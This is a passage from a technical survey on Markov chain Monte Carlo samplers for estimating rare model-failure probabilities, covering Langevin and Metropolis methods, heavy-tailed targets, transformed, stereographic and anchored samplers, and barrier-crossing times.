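The correction also requires exact density ratios. If the score is an average over a few random replies, it changes each time it is computed, so MALA's acceptance step uses the wrong ratio. Chok lists noisy gradients among the cases where an unadjusted method is sensible, along with early exploration and models so large that the correction's extra computation outweighs the harm from bias. He advises repeating the run at several small step sizes to see whether the estimate changes. In the Gaussian example, halving h from 0.1 to 0.05 would lower P(X > 5) from 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.0 × 10⁻⁷, which would reveal the bias if there were enough samples to detect the difference.

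ULA's bias does little harm when the goal is to find failures, because the tester can run the model on any input the chain produces and check that it fails. The bias matters more when estimating the probability of failure, because importance sampling divides by the density the samples came from, and ULA's density is unknown outside special cases like the Gaussian.

Conditioned targets cut D off below a score level γ, and ULA also steps outside the region they allow. Inside that region, the gradient of the log density equals the gradient of log D, so it contains no information about the boundary. MALA and random-walk Metropolis reject moves out of the region because the density there is zero, which makes them the natural choice inside multilevel splitting, including splitting over a language model's activations.

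### What the newest guarantees say about each

Under Pedrotti and Whalley's assumptions, ULA reaches a scaled W₂ error of ε in about 12κ√d/ε steps, times a logarithmic factor, when ε is small. With d = 1,000, κ = 10 and ε = 0.1, this is roughly 38,000 steps times the logarithmic factor. The earlier bounds were larger by a factor of order √d/ε. The 1/ε factor remains because halving ULA's bias requires halving the step size, which doubles the number of steps.

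MALA has no such bias, so the number of steps it needs grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required. *A spectral gap for Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm* (Qin, 2026) cites the known result that MALA needs on the order of κ√d steps, up to logarithms, from a warm start. A start is warm if no region has a starting probability more than M times its target probability, for some moderate M. A tester who starts a chain from a single known failure does not have a warm start.

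Qin's own result concerns the variance of averages over a long run, which is closer to what an estimator needs. If κ is fixed above 1, then for every fixed step size there is a target and a quantity for which MALA's variance is at least of order d/log d times that of independent draws. Drawing a new step size uniformly between zero and a maximum H before each proposal reduces the worst case to order √(d log d). At a million dimensions these expressions are about 72,000 and 3,700, though unknown constants multiply both. The change takes almost no work to implement and leaves the target exactly π, but it may not help on every problem. ChatGPT suggested the approach and developed the main proof arguments. Qin checked them and provided machine-checkable proofs in Lean.

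These results for both samplers assume that −log π curves upward everywhere, which rules out a target with two separate clusters of failures. One of Qin's by-products does not need that assumption. It requires only that the gradient change at a bounded rate L, and it bounds the probability r(x) that MALA rejects from a state x drawn from the target:

(E[r(x)^p])^(1/p) ≤ C·L·h·√(p(d + p)),

for any p ≥ 1 and small enough h, with C a universal constant. Taking a high power p makes the average sensitive to rare bad regions. If h is small enough for the right-hand side to be 0.05 with p = 10, then the states from which MALA rejects more than half its proposals have a total probability of at most (0.05/0.5)¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰. Since C has no stated value, the bound doesn't tell a user which h to choose. It does show that shrinking the step can make the sticking region much rarer than the failures themselves,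 as long as the gradient is well behaved.

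## What heavy tails do to these samplers

On a heavy-tailed distribution, the gradient of the log density shrinks toward zero with distance, so a chain far out in the tail has almost no drift back toward the center. ULA's explosions and MALA's sticking have the opposite cause, a gradient that grows too fast with distance.

### A gradient that fades with distance

Student's t with ν degrees of freedom has a density proportional to (1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2), so

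∇log π(x) = −(ν + 1)x / (ν + x²).

The pull toward the centre is strongest at x = √ν and then shrinks, roughly as (ν + 1)/x.

The Cauchy distribution is Student's t with ν = 1. At x = 100 and h = 0.1, a ULA step for this distribution pulls the state inward by 0.002 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.45. For a standard Gaussian, the pull would be 10. The Cauchy chain is therefore almost a plain random walk this far out, although the region still matters because about 0.64% of the probability lies beyond ±100.

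A plain random walk with this noise takes about 50,000 steps to wander 100 units, because its typical distance grows only with the square root of the number of steps. The Cauchy chain usually takes far longer to get there, since most of its trips outward turn back early. For the Langevin diffusion, the mean time to travel from 0 to ±R is

∫₀ᴿ (1 + x²) arctan(x) dx ≈ πR³/6.

With R = 100 and h = 0.1, this comes to about 5.2 million steps. Returning from 100 to the centre takes another 50,000 steps on average. Independent draws from the same distribution would fall beyond ±100 about once in every 157.

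The Metropolis–Hastings correction doesn't help. Random-walk Metropolis accepts a step from 100 to 100.45 with probability 0.991, because the density is nearly the same at both points. *The Random Walk Metropolis* (2010) notes that acceptance approaches 100% in Cauchy tails for proposals in either direction. A chain stuck in the tail can therefore have a very high acceptance rate.

### The loss of exponential convergence

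A chain is geometrically ergodic if the total variation distance between its distribution after n steps and its long-run distribution is at most V(x)ρⁿ, where ρ is below 1 and V(x) depends on the starting point x. This distance is the most that any event's probability differs between the two distributions.

Jarner and Tweedie (2003), in *Necessary conditions for geometric and polynomial ergodicity of random-walk-type Markov chains*, proved that many chains cannot be geometrically ergodic on heavy tails. Their result applies to chains that mostly make local moves, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a distance K such that, from any state, the next move is shorter than K with probability above 1 − ε. If such a chain is geometrically ergodic, then the average of exp(s|x|) over its long-run distribution is finite for some s > 0, which is impossible if that distribution is heavy-tailed.

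A chain whose moves never exceed K needs at least r/K steps to return to the center from a distance r. If the starting point comes from a Cauchy distribution, the chance of starting more than nK away falls only like 1/n, so the chance that the chain has not returned after n steps cannot fall exponentially.

Random-walk Metropolis always meets the condition because its proposals have the same spread everywhere. ULA and MALA meet it when the gradient is bounded, as it is for Student's t. Mengersen and Tweedie proved the result in 1996 for random-walk Metropolis with proposals of finite average length. Jarner and Tweedie later removed that restriction, so even proposals with Cauchy-distributed lengths cannot restore geometric ergodicity.

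A more accurate discretisation would not make the Langevin samplers fast, because the diffusion they approximate is also slow. *Heavy-Tailed Sampling via Transformed Unadjusted Langevin Algorithm* (He, Balasubramanian and Erdogdu, 2022) cites a theorem of Roberts and Tweedie that the diffusion does not converge exponentially fast if the gradient of log π tends to zero far from the centre.

Liu, Zhou and Livingstone (2026), in *A note on diffusive/random-walk behaviour in Metropolis-Hastings algorithms*, show that a Metropolis-adjusted chain isn't geometrically ergodic if its proposals, run as a chain without rejection, aren't geometrically ergodic and its acceptance probability tends to 1 fast enough in the tail. The result can fail if acceptance tends to 1 too slowly. For a Gaussian target, they construct a proposal that usually moves inward but occasionally attempts an enormous jump. These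 jumps prevent the uncorrected chain from being geometrically ergodic. The correction rejects nearly all of them and restores geometric ergodicity, even though average acceptance still tends to 1.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, another widely used gradient method, gives the state a random velocity, follows a smooth path for several small steps, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint. Far out in a heavy tail, the gradient hardly bends the path, so the state moves in a nearly straight line. Twenty small steps in one direction carry it 20 times as far as one step, whereas 20 independent random steps of the same size carry it only about 4.5 times as far. Crossing a given stretch of tail therefore takes about a twentieth of the gradient computations that independent steps would need. But if the path length is fixed, the moves are still local in Jarner and Tweedie's sense, and their theorem still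 applies. *Sub-Cauchy Sampling* (2026) cites a 2019 theorem by Livingstone and colleagues for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's loss of geometric ergodicity in heavy tails.

### How slow the convergence is

When a density's tails fall like a power of distance, the best available convergence rates are powers of the number of steps. Jarner and Roberts (2007) derived such rates for random-walk Metropolis and Langevin algorithms in *Convergence of Heavy-tailed Monte Carlo Markov Chain Algorithms*. In Liu, Zhou and Livingstone's restatement for Gaussian random-walk Metropolis in one dimension, if the density falls like |x|^(−(1+ν)), the total variation distance to the target after n steps shrinks like n^(−ν/2). Jarner and Tweedie proved that the rates for both kinds of algorithm are tight, so the extra computation for the gradient doesn't improve the exponent.

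| Degrees of freedom ν | Probability beyond ±100 | Exponent ν/2 | Increase in steps for a tenfold smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cauchy) | 6.4 × 10⁻³ | 0.5 | 100 times |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 | 4.6 times |
| 5 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.5 | 2.5 times |

A geometrically ergodic chain would need only a fixed number of additional steps for each tenfold reduction. The constants in front of these powers also depend on the starting point. At h = 0.1, a Cauchy chain started from a known failure at x = 1,000 would take about 5 million steps to reach the centre, so a burn-in of 10,000 steps would remove almost none of the starting point's influence.

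Jarner and Roberts found that random-walk Metropolis converges at a faster polynomial rate when its proposals have heavier tails. This only helps if the steps have infinite variance, because any proposal with finite variance leaves the exponent at ν/2. If the probability of a step longer than y falls like y^(−η), with η below 1, Jarner and Tweedie's theorems cap the exponent at ν/η. For a Cauchy target and η = 0.5, the cap is 2, compared with 0.5 for Gaussian steps. According to *The Random Walk Metropolis*, the exponent can be made arbitrarily large by giving the proposal heavy enough tails. Convergence is still polynomial, and whether such steps are useful in practice is a question about samplers built specifically for heavy tails.

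Some heavy-tailed densities fall faster than any power of |x|, for example one proportional to exp(−√|x|). Their gradients fade more slowly than those of power-law tails, so the diffusion returns sooner. *Concentration analysis of multivariate elliptic diffusion processes* (Aeckerle-Willems, Strauch and Trottner, 2022) studies drifts that shrink like |x|^(−q) with q between 0 and 1. Apart from a polynomial factor, its bound on the distance at time t falls like exp(−(ct)^((1−q)/(1+q))) for some constant c. For exp(−√|x|), q is 0.5 and the power of t is one third. This is slower than exponential convergence but eventually faster than any rate in the table.

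*Rate optimality of Random walk Metropolis algorithm in high-dimension* (2014) shows that the number of steps random-walk Metropolis needs grows like d² on a class of heavy-tailed targets, where d is the dimension, but like d on light-tailed ones. Going from one dimension to a thousand therefore multiplies the number of steps by a million on those heavy-tailed targets.

The difference follows from a rough calculation. To keep a reasonable acceptance rate, the chain must take steps so small that each changes its distance from the centre by only about 1/√d. A random walk needs about n² steps to travel n times the length of one step. For a Gaussian vector, the distance from the centre varies by only about 0.7, however large d is, so the chain covers the range in about d steps. For a multivariate Student's t vector, the distance varies by an amount of order √d, about d times the change from a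 single step, so the chain needs about d² steps.

### The right power law, reached slowly

The mathematician John Lamperti's criterion determines whether the fading pull is enough to bring the chain back. Let μ(x) be the average change in one step from a large positive x, and let s² be the average squared change. If 2xμ(x) stays above s², the chain escapes to infinity. If it stays below −s², the chain returns in a finite average time and has a long-run distribution. If it stays between −s² and s², the chain returns, but the average return time is infinite.

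For ULA on Student's t, μ(x) is close to −h(ν + 1)/x and s² is close to 2h. Therefore

2xμ(x)/s² ≈ −(ν + 1),

which is below −1 for every positive ν. The step size cancels, so no choice of h makes the chain escape. The same ratio determines the tail of the long-run distribution, whose density should fall like x^(−(ν+1)), exactly as the target's does.

Brešar, Mijatović and Roberts (2025), in *Ergodic Central limit theorem for subgeometric Markov chains*, prove what this heuristic suggests. Their theorem covers smooth densities in any dimension whose tails fall like a power of distance, under mild regularity conditions on the tail. It shows that ULA with any fixed step size has a long-run distribution with the same tail exponent as the target. Gürbüzbalaban, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Langevin Algorithms*, warn that heavy tails can lead to instability or divergence in standard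 Langevin algorithms. The theorem rules out divergence for ULA with Gaussian noise on these targets, but the chain is slow.

Even with the right exponent, ULA could get the tail probability wrong through the constant in front of the power. On the Cauchy distribution, expanding ULA's long-run density to first order in h gives a far-tail probability that is too high by a factor of about 1 + h/8, or about 1% at h = 0.1. On the standard Gaussian, the same step size nearly doubled P(X > 5). ULA's bias is therefore a minor concern on the Cauchy tail, and removing it with MALA would not fix the slow convergence.

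Brešar and colleagues also show that ULA converges to its long-run distribution at a polynomial rate with exponent ν/2, up to arbitrarily small changes in the exponent. The underlying diffusion has the same exponent. In the Wasserstein-2 distance, the exponent is (ν − 2)/4 when ν is above 2. For ν = 3 that is 0.25, so reducing the distance tenfold takes 10,000 times as many steps. They say their method could also be applied to random-walk Metropolis, MALA and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

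### What the analyst sees

Suppose the Cauchy chain is run from the centre for a million steps at h = 0.1 to estimate the probability beyond ±100. If the chain is approximated by the continuous diffusion, about five runs in six never reach ±100, so their estimate is zero. The estimates from the remaining runs average around 3%, nearly five times the true value of 0.64%.

The zero estimates come with few warning signs. A chain that has not yet reached ±100 still spends, on average, between 5% and 6% of its time beyond ±10, where the true share is 6.3%. Its histogram therefore looks right, and its running average of the failure count stays at zero. Repeating the run may only add false confidence, since three independent chains started at the centre all return zero more than half the time.

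A run of ten million steps contains about 64,000 states beyond ±100 on average. These states come from roughly two excursions, so the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If they were independent, the relative error would be about 0.4%.

Power and Vasdekis (2025), in *Some aspects of robustness in modern Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, ran MALA on the Cauchy distribution to estimate P(X ≥ 5), which is 6.3% and so not a rare event. Over 100 runs, the average squared relative error was only just below 0.8 after 10,000 steps. About 19 independent draws would have given the same accuracy. Power and Vasdekis had tuned the step size for efficiency, choosing h = 10, and they warn that other choices can do considerably worse. A step that large crosses the tail much faster than h = 0.1 but is too long for the narrow centre, and no single step size suits both regions.

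Error bars can also fail. They normally rely on a central limit theorem, under which the error of a long-run average becomes Gaussian and shrinks like 1/√n. Brešar and colleagues prove that this theorem fails for ULA when ν is below 2 and the quantity being averaged is the share of time spent beyond a fixed distance. The variance that the error bar depends on is then infinite, but software that computes a standard error from the samples will still print a finite number, because every finite run has a finite sample variance.

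The central limit theorem fails when ν is below 2 because excursions away from the centre can last too long. The chance that an excursion lasts more than n steps falls like n^(−(1+ν/2)), so for these values of ν the variance of its length is infinite. One excursion can then account for a large part of the total error, however long the run. The theorem also fails for estimates of the share of time spent in a bounded failure region near the centre, because the sampler is outside that region during each excursion.

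For ν above 2, bounded quantities such as failure frequencies have finite variance. *Limit theorems for some adaptive MCMC algorithms with subgeometric kernels* (2009) applies a central limit theorem to a self-tuning version of MALA on a heavy-tailed target. Unbounded quantities need lighter tails to have finite variance. For ULA, the average of |x|^s has finite variance when 2s is below ν − 2 and infinite variance when 2s is between ν − 2 and ν.

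Even when the variance is finite and a central limit theorem holds, the variance can be enormous. With ν = 3 and h = 0.1, the sampler takes about 3 billion steps on average to reach ±100 from the centre, while independent draws would take about 450,000. A run of ten million steps would therefore probably not reach ±100 at all.

Geometric ergodicity doesn't guarantee fast convergence. Cutting the Cauchy density off at ±10¹⁰⁰ makes random-walk Metropolis geometrically ergodic, but the cutoff would have no detectable effect on any practical run. *General state space Markov chains and MCMC algorithms* uses a similar pair of chains to show that a chain's convergence class alone doesn't determine how it behaves in practice. It is more useful to compare the length of a typical excursion with the length of the run.

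### Where heavy tails come from

Many rare-failure problems have no heavy tails in this sense. Token sequences of limited length form a finite set, pixel values are bounded, and Gaussian vectors have light tails. Heavy tails become a problem when the analyst chooses or fits a heavy-tailed distribution for continuous inputs.

Power and Vasdekis list models of extreme events, such as those in finance, and models built to tolerate outliers as examples where heavy tails arise. A tester might choose Student's t so that the input distribution includes occasional wild sensor readings. Fitted distributions of a network's internal activations can also be heavy-tailed, as Parulekar and Liu found for language models.

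Heavy tails can also arise when sampling over a model's weights to average a failure probability over many plausible models. Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues note that researchers in Bayesian deep learning sometimes give the weights heavy-tailed priors. The data can contribute too. *Diffeomorphic Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2026) considers a classification problem with two perfectly separable classes. Scaling up the weights of a separating boundary never makes the fit worse, so only the prior limits their size. With a weak prior, the resulting distribution is heavy-tailed, and standard samplers mix slowly or fail.

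A heavy-tailed target stays heavy-tailed after conditioning on a high score. For a standard Gaussian conditioned on X > 5, the average value is only about 5.2, so the chain has a narrow range to explore. For a Cauchy conditioned on X > 100, about half the probability lies beyond 200 and a tenth beyond 1,000. In multilevel splitting, a step size that worked at the first level can therefore be far too small at later ones.

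A heavy tail can also come from the choice of coordinates. If z is a standard Gaussian and x = exp(z), then x has a heavy-tailed log-normal distribution, with ∇log π(x) = −(1 + log x)/x. At x = 100 the gradient is only −0.056, so a Langevin chain running on x would move almost at random. The same point in the other coordinate is z = 4.6, where the gradient is −4.6. The event x > 100 has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ in either coordinate, but only a chain running on z gets a useful pull toward the centre.

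## Samplers built for heavy tails

An ordinary chain is slow on a heavy tail because its steps stay the same size while the pull toward the centre weakens. A sampler built for heavy tails can move in transformed coordinates, make long jumps, or take larger steps farther from the centre. Each approach has its own requirements and drawbacks.

### Changing the coordinates

Johnson and Geyer (2012), in *Variable Transformation to Obtain Geometric Ergodicity in the Random-Walk Metropolis Algorithm*, choose a smooth one-to-one map x = h(y), run random-walk Metropolis on y, and convert every state back to x. The density of y is

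π_h(y) = π(h(y)) · |det ∇h(y)|.

The Jacobian determinant accounts for how much the map stretches space at y. A one-to-one map leaves total variation distance unchanged, so if the chain on y is geometrically ergodic, the converted chain on x is too.

The Cauchy distribution with x = sinh(y) = (e^y − e^(−y))/2 is a simple example:

1. The Cauchy density is 1/(π(1 + x²)), with π here the number. Since 1 + sinh²(y) = cosh²(y), it becomes 1/(π cosh²(y)).
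2. The derivative of sinh(y) is cosh(y), which is the Jacobian term.
3. The product is 1/(π cosh(y)), which falls like e^(−|y|).

The gradient of the log density is now −tanh(y), so the pull approaches a constant instead of zero. The point x = 100 becomes y = 5.3. With h = 0.1, ULA on y returns from there in about 50 steps, while ULA on x takes 50,000. The average time to reach ±100 from the centre falls from 5.2 million steps to about 1,500.

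Without the Jacobian term, the chain would sample a density proportional to 1/cosh²(y). The tail in x would then be lighter, and the estimate of P(|X| > 100) would be about 130 times too low.

He and colleagues apply ULA to the transformed density, a method they call the transformed unadjusted Langevin algorithm. Their map moves each point along the ray from the origin. Outside a central ball, it changes a point's distance from the origin from r to e^(br²), where b is a constant. Inside the ball, it uses a smooth formula that joins up with this one. For a d-dimensional Student's t with ν degrees of freedom, the density contributes an inward pull of about 2b(d + ν)r far from the origin, and the Jacobian term reduces this by 2bdr. This leaves a pull of about 2bνr, which is linear in r like that of a Gaussian.

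The bound by He and colleagues on the number of steps for Student's t is of order e^(2d)·d^(d+1)/ε, up to logarithms, where ε is the permitted error in Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two distributions). At d = 10, the factor in front of 1/ε is about 5 × 10¹⁹. For several other densities with nearly the same tails, the bound is only of order d/ε. He and colleagues attribute the improvement to slightly lighter tails, but one of these densities has a slightly heavier tail than Student's t when d is above 2. The difference therefore seems to come from how well the map fits the whole density. The sampler may also need fewer steps on Student's t than this upper bound.

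A map that is too strong for the tail causes a different problem. If the input distribution is Gaussian and the analyst still uses x = sinh(y), the first ULA step from x = 10 with h = 0.1 lands near x = −520, and the chain then diverges. Without the map, ULA would have returned to the center of the Gaussian.

The map also steepens the score. By the chain rule, the gradient of s(sinh(y)) is s′(x) times cosh(y), and cosh(y) is about 100 at x = 100. A tilted target that was stable in x can therefore be unstable in y. Conditioned targets avoid this problem because they don't use the score's gradient.

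### Moving the chain to a sphere

Yang, Łatuszyński and Roberts (2022), in *Stereographic Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, wrap the whole d-dimensional space around a sphere in d + 1 dimensions. The origin goes to the south pole, points at distance R go to the equator, and points very far away in any direction go close to the north pole. One step of their random-walk sampler is as follows:

1. Map the current state x to the sphere.
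2. Add Gaussian noise along the surface's tangent and rescale the result to lie on the sphere again.
3. Map the new point back to y, and accept it with probability min{1, π(y)(R² + ‖y‖²)^d / [π(x)(R² + ‖x‖²)^d]}.

The extra factors are the Jacobian of the projection. For the one-dimensional Cauchy with R = 1, they cancel the density exactly, so the target is uniform on a circle and the sampler accepts every proposal. A move of half a radian from x = 100 leads to about 3.8 in one direction and, through the point at infinity, to about −4.1 in the other.

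Yang and colleagues prove that the sampler is uniformly ergodic if π is positive and continuous and π(x)(R² + ‖x‖²)^d is bounded. Uniform ergodicity means that the sampler converges exponentially fast, with one bound for all starting points. A Gaussian always meets the boundedness condition. The density of Student's t with ν degrees of freedom falls like ‖x‖^(−(ν+d)), so it meets the condition only if ν is at least d. With ν = 3 and d = 10, the density on the sphere is infinite at the north pole, and a chain that gets close to the pole rejects almost every move away from it.

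The method needs no gradient and takes little more computation per step than random-walk Metropolis, but it needs a sensible centre and R. If R is far too large, for example, most of the target maps to a small patch around the south pole, and the sampler accepts only very small steps. *Adaptive Stereographic MCMC* (Bell, Łatuszyński and Roberts, 2024) adjusts these parameters during the run.

### Long jumps

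Random-walk Metropolis can keep its original coordinates and draw its steps from a heavy-tailed distribution. Convergence is then faster, though still polynomial. Suppose the target is Cauchy and the steps are Cauchy-distributed with scale 0.45. From x = 100, about one proposal in 520 lands within 50 units of the centre. From x = 1,000, about one in 5,200 lands within 500 units. The time to halve the distance therefore grows in proportion to the distance, whereas with Gaussian steps it grows with the square of the distance.

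This advantage shrinks in high dimensions because a long jump must also go in the right direction. In ten dimensions, from a point 100 units from the centre, only about one direction in 3,500 passes within 50 units of the centre.

Behme and Lütke Schwienhorst (2026), in *Lévy Langevin Monte Carlo for sampling from heavy-tailed target distributions*, use jumps only to go outward and a deterministic drift to come back. Their state is a positive number. At random times, on average once per unit of time, the sampler adds a positive jump drawn from a distribution μ. Between jumps, the state moves down with velocity

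φ(x) = −(1/π(x)) ∫₀ˣ π(u) · μ(jump > x − u) du.

The integral is the rate at which jumps carry probability upward past x when the state has distribution π. The drift carries probability downward past x at rate |φ(x)|π(x). The formula makes these rates equal at every x, which is why π can be the long-run distribution.

The process converges exponentially fast in continuous time if the jumps have a heavy enough tail. If the target's tail probability falls like x^(−ρ), jumps whose tail probability falls like x^(−ρ′), with 0 < ρ′ < ρ, are heavy enough. Behme and Lütke Schwienhorst give similar choices of jumps for log-normal tails and for tails like exp(−√x).

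For example, suppose the target density is 1/(1 + x)² and a jump exceeds z with probability 1/√(1 + z). At x = 100 the drift is about −1,030 per unit of time, so the state returns almost at once. With exponential jumps of mean 1, the drift there is only −1.02. Because the jumps push the state up by an average of 1 per unit of time, the net drift is −0.02, and the process is nearly an ordinary random walk again.

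Simulations on four artificial densities, some with sudden jumps or ripples, agree with this. Samplers with heavy-tailed jumps filled the tail after 15 units of time, while those with exponential jumps had produced no samples above 20 after 45 units.

The method needs no gradient or normalising constant, and the density can be discontinuous. The main drawback is that every drift evaluation requires an integral over all smaller values. The theory and experiments also cover only one dimension, while a model's inputs usually have many.

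Earlier samplers of this type drew their noise from stable distributions, a heavy-tailed family that includes the Cauchy. Behme and Lütke Schwienhorst point out that those samplers must approximate both the noise and the drift, whereas their own sampler can simulate its jumps exactly.

### A limit on Gaussian noise

He, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *A Separation in Heavy-Tailed Sampling*, compare Gaussian and stable noise inside the proximal sampler, which alternates two draws:

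1. Draw y by adding Gaussian noise of variance η to each coordinate of x.
2. Draw a new x from the density proportional to π(x) · exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2η)).

If the second draw is exact, the sampler has no discretisation bias. But He, Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues prove that on a class of heavy-tailed targets, the number of rounds must grow like a power of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error in chi-squared divergence. With stable noise instead of Gaussian noise, the number of rounds need only grow in proportion to log(1/ε).

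The Cauchy distribution again shows why. Suppose that y = 100. With Gaussian noise of variance 1, the second draw reaches the neighbourhood of the centre with a probability below e^(−4,900). With Cauchy noise of scale 1, the second draw has a density proportional to

1 / [(1 + x²)(1 + (x − 100)²)].

This distribution is symmetric about 50, with one peak at the centre of the target and an equal peak near 100. The chain therefore has an even chance of returning to the centre in a single round. The chance is the same for y = 1,000 or y = 1,000,000.

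The second draw is itself a sampling problem, and the harder it is, the more computation each round takes. The barrier applies to Gaussian noise of a fixed size in the original coordinates. The transformed chains avoid it by changing the coordinates, and what Gaussian noise can do when its size depends on the state remains an open question.

### Noise that grows with distance

Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues let the noise grow. Write U for −log π and choose a second function U₀, the reference potential. Their anchored Langevin algorithm is

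x' = x − h·a(x)∇U₀(x) + √(2h·a(x)) ξ, with a(x) = exp(U(x) − U₀(x)).

Each update is an ordinary ULA step for U₀ with step size h·a(x). Without a(x), the chain would sample the wrong distribution. a(x) corrects this by making the chain move faster through regions where U₀ gives too much probability.

For Student's t centred at zero with equal spread in every direction, they take q(x) = 1 + ‖x‖²/ν and β = (d + ν)/2 − 1, and set U₀ = β log q. Then a(x) = q(x), and the update becomes

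x' = x − (2hβ/ν)x + √(2h·q(x)) ξ.

The pull is now proportional to distance, as it is for a Gaussian. With d = 1, ν = 3 and h = 0.1, a step from x = 100 has a pull of 6.7 and noise with a standard deviation of 26, compared with 0.004 and 0.45 for ULA. If an anchored chain starts at 1,000, its expected position falls to about 1 after 100 steps.

The anchored diffusion converges exponentially fast for Student's t with ν above 2. For the discretised algorithm, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues bound the Wasserstein-2 error by a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of steps plus a bias of order √h. The bound requires d + ν > 2 + dκ, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the distribution's scale matrix. This means ν > 2 when the spread is equal in all directions (κ = 1), but ν > 12 when d = 10 and κ = 2.

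Feng, Nguyen and Zhu (2026), in *Underdamped Anchored Langevin Dynamics*, add momentum. The state now has a velocity V as well as a position X:

dV = −γV dt − a(X)∇U₀(X) dt + √(2γ) dB

dX = a(X)V dt

Here γ is a friction constant and B is Brownian motion. For Student's t with equal spread, they prove exponential convergence in continuous time when ν is above 8, in any dimension. They also prove that the discretised algorithm needs on the order of √d/ε steps for a Wasserstein-2 error of ε, compared with d/ε² in the bound for the version without momentum. This second result requires U − U₀ to be bounded, but for Student's t the difference is log q, which grows without limit. The result therefore doesn't cover the heavy-tailed targets in their experiments.

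Those experiments cover Student's t in 1, 3, 5 and 10 dimensions with ν equal to 3, 5, 10, 12 and 20. Feng and colleagues used step sizes of 0.05 and 0.01 and ran each setting twice, with many parallel chains. The momentum version often diverged:

| Step size | ν = 3 | ν = 5 | ν = 10 | ν = 12 | ν = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 of 8 runs | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| 0.01 | 8 of 8 runs | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

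The failures at ν = 10 and ν = 12 all occurred in ten dimensions, and they lie inside the range where the continuous-time theorem holds. The factor q(X) in the position update causes these failures. At a distance of 100 with ν = 3, q(X) is about 3,300, so a velocity of 1 moves the state 33 units in one step of 0.01, and the next step is even larger.

A tamed version replaces q in the position update with q/(1 + √h·q), which never exceeds 1/√h. It did not diverge in any of 80 runs, but it was less accurate. At a step of 0.01, its bias was 17 to 22 times that of the untamed version in the settings where the untamed version did not diverge and had measurable bias.

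At the same step size, anchoring without momentum had 9 to 80 times less Wasserstein-2 bias than plain ULA on the reference potential U₀. The untamed momentum version had 15 to 20 times less. In ten dimensions, the tamed version had about as much bias as plain ULA.

These ratios need careful interpretation because plain ULA was sampling a different distribution from the target. It sampled the density proportional to exp(−U₀), which has the tail of a Student's t with ν − 2 degrees of freedom. At ν = 10 that density has a variance of 1.67 per coordinate, while the target's is 1.25, and no step size would remove the error. The comparison shows that the factor a(x) corrects for the wrong reference, but not how much better anchoring is than ULA run directly on the Student's t, which has a smooth density.

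The theory also covers the milder tails. At ν = 10 in one dimension, the probability beyond ±100 is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, so an analyst would rarely need a special sampler there. At ν = 3, the far tail matters more and ordinary chains perform poorly, but the untamed momentum version always diverged. The earlier anchored algorithm is the more promising of the two at ν = 3, though a small Wasserstein-2 error still guarantees little about a rare event's probability.

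### Which remedy to use

If the analyst chose the input distribution, its tail weight is known and a change of variables is usually the best option. Often an exact one exists. For example, a multivariate Student's t vector is a Gaussian vector divided by √(w/ν), where w is an independent chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom. The chain can run on the Gaussian vector and log w, neither of which has a heavy tail, and the model still receives the t vector computed from them. For a single Cauchy input, matching quantiles with a Gaussian turns x = 100 into about 2.7. If only a formula for the density is available, the analyst can use a radial map or, for ν above 2, anchored Langevin without momentum.

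When the tail weight is unknown, the stereographic sampler is the safer choice in low dimensions because it handles Gaussian and power-law tails with the same rule, if ν is at least d. An exponential map with an unadjusted sampler can explode if the tail is light, and anchoring requires ν to set β. The tail probability itself depends heavily on ν, so it remains uncertain whichever sampler is used.

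**In high dimensions**, the stereographic condition ν ≥ d is hard to satisfy, and long jumps in random directions rarely land near the centre. Exact changes of variables have neither problem. Anchored Langevin without momentum is a reasonable alternative if the target has a similar spread in all directions, but its theoretical condition quickly becomes restrictive when the spread varies by direction.

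When gradients are unavailable, random-walk Metropolis works in transformed coordinates or on the sphere, and needs only density ratios. Both versions also suit multilevel splitting. Lévy Langevin Monte Carlo is another option for a single positive input, especially one with a discontinuous density.

Changing variables has the clearest record in failure estimation. Structural engineers routinely convert uncertain loads and material strengths to independent Gaussians before running multilevel splitting, and Eshra et al. also run their chains over Gaussian vectors. The evidence for Lévy Langevin Monte Carlo and for anchored sampling of heavy tails comes from synthetic densities. Feng et al. and Gürbüzbalaban et al. also fitted classifiers to real data, but those problems were difficult because the density had kinks, and they measured classification accuracy rather than the probability of a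 rare failure.

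## Whether a chain reaches isolated failure regions

A failure region can lie far from ordinary inputs and still be easy to reach. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian numbers, the model fails above 4.75, and the score is the input itself. On the target tilted by exp(5x), a ULA chain that starts at 0 with h = 0.1 has an average position of 4.5 after 22 steps. It moves this quickly because the score rises all the way to the failure region. Distance alone is rarely the problem, except in heavy tails, where the pull fades.

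A chain can miss a failure region for other reasons. A barrier, meaning a stretch of very low probability, may lie between the chain and the region. Or the score may be flat, meaning it is no higher near the failure than anywhere else. The remedies for barriers mostly don't help when the score is flat.

### The wait at a barrier

A target density π(x) proportional to exp(−B(x² − 1)²) has equal peaks at −1 and 1, which can represent two clusters of failures. The density at 0, between the peaks, is e^(−B) times its value at the peaks. The peaks of π are wells of U = −log π, separated by a barrier of height B.

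The Eyring–Kramers formula, which comes from the theory of chemical reaction rates, gives the average time that the Langevin diffusion takes to get from one well to the other:

mean time ≈ 2π / √(U″(well) · |U″(top)|) · e^B.

Here U″ is 8B at the bottom of each well and −4B at the top of the barrier, so the mean time is about 1.11 · e^B / B. Dividing this time by the step size gives the number of ULA steps. In higher dimensions, the factor multiplying the exponential depends on the curvature in every direction, but the mean time still grows exponentially with the barrier height.

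| Barrier height B | Density at the top relative to the peaks | Mean steps to cross at h = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 × 10⁻³ | 33 thousand |
| 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 million |
| 15 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 240 million |
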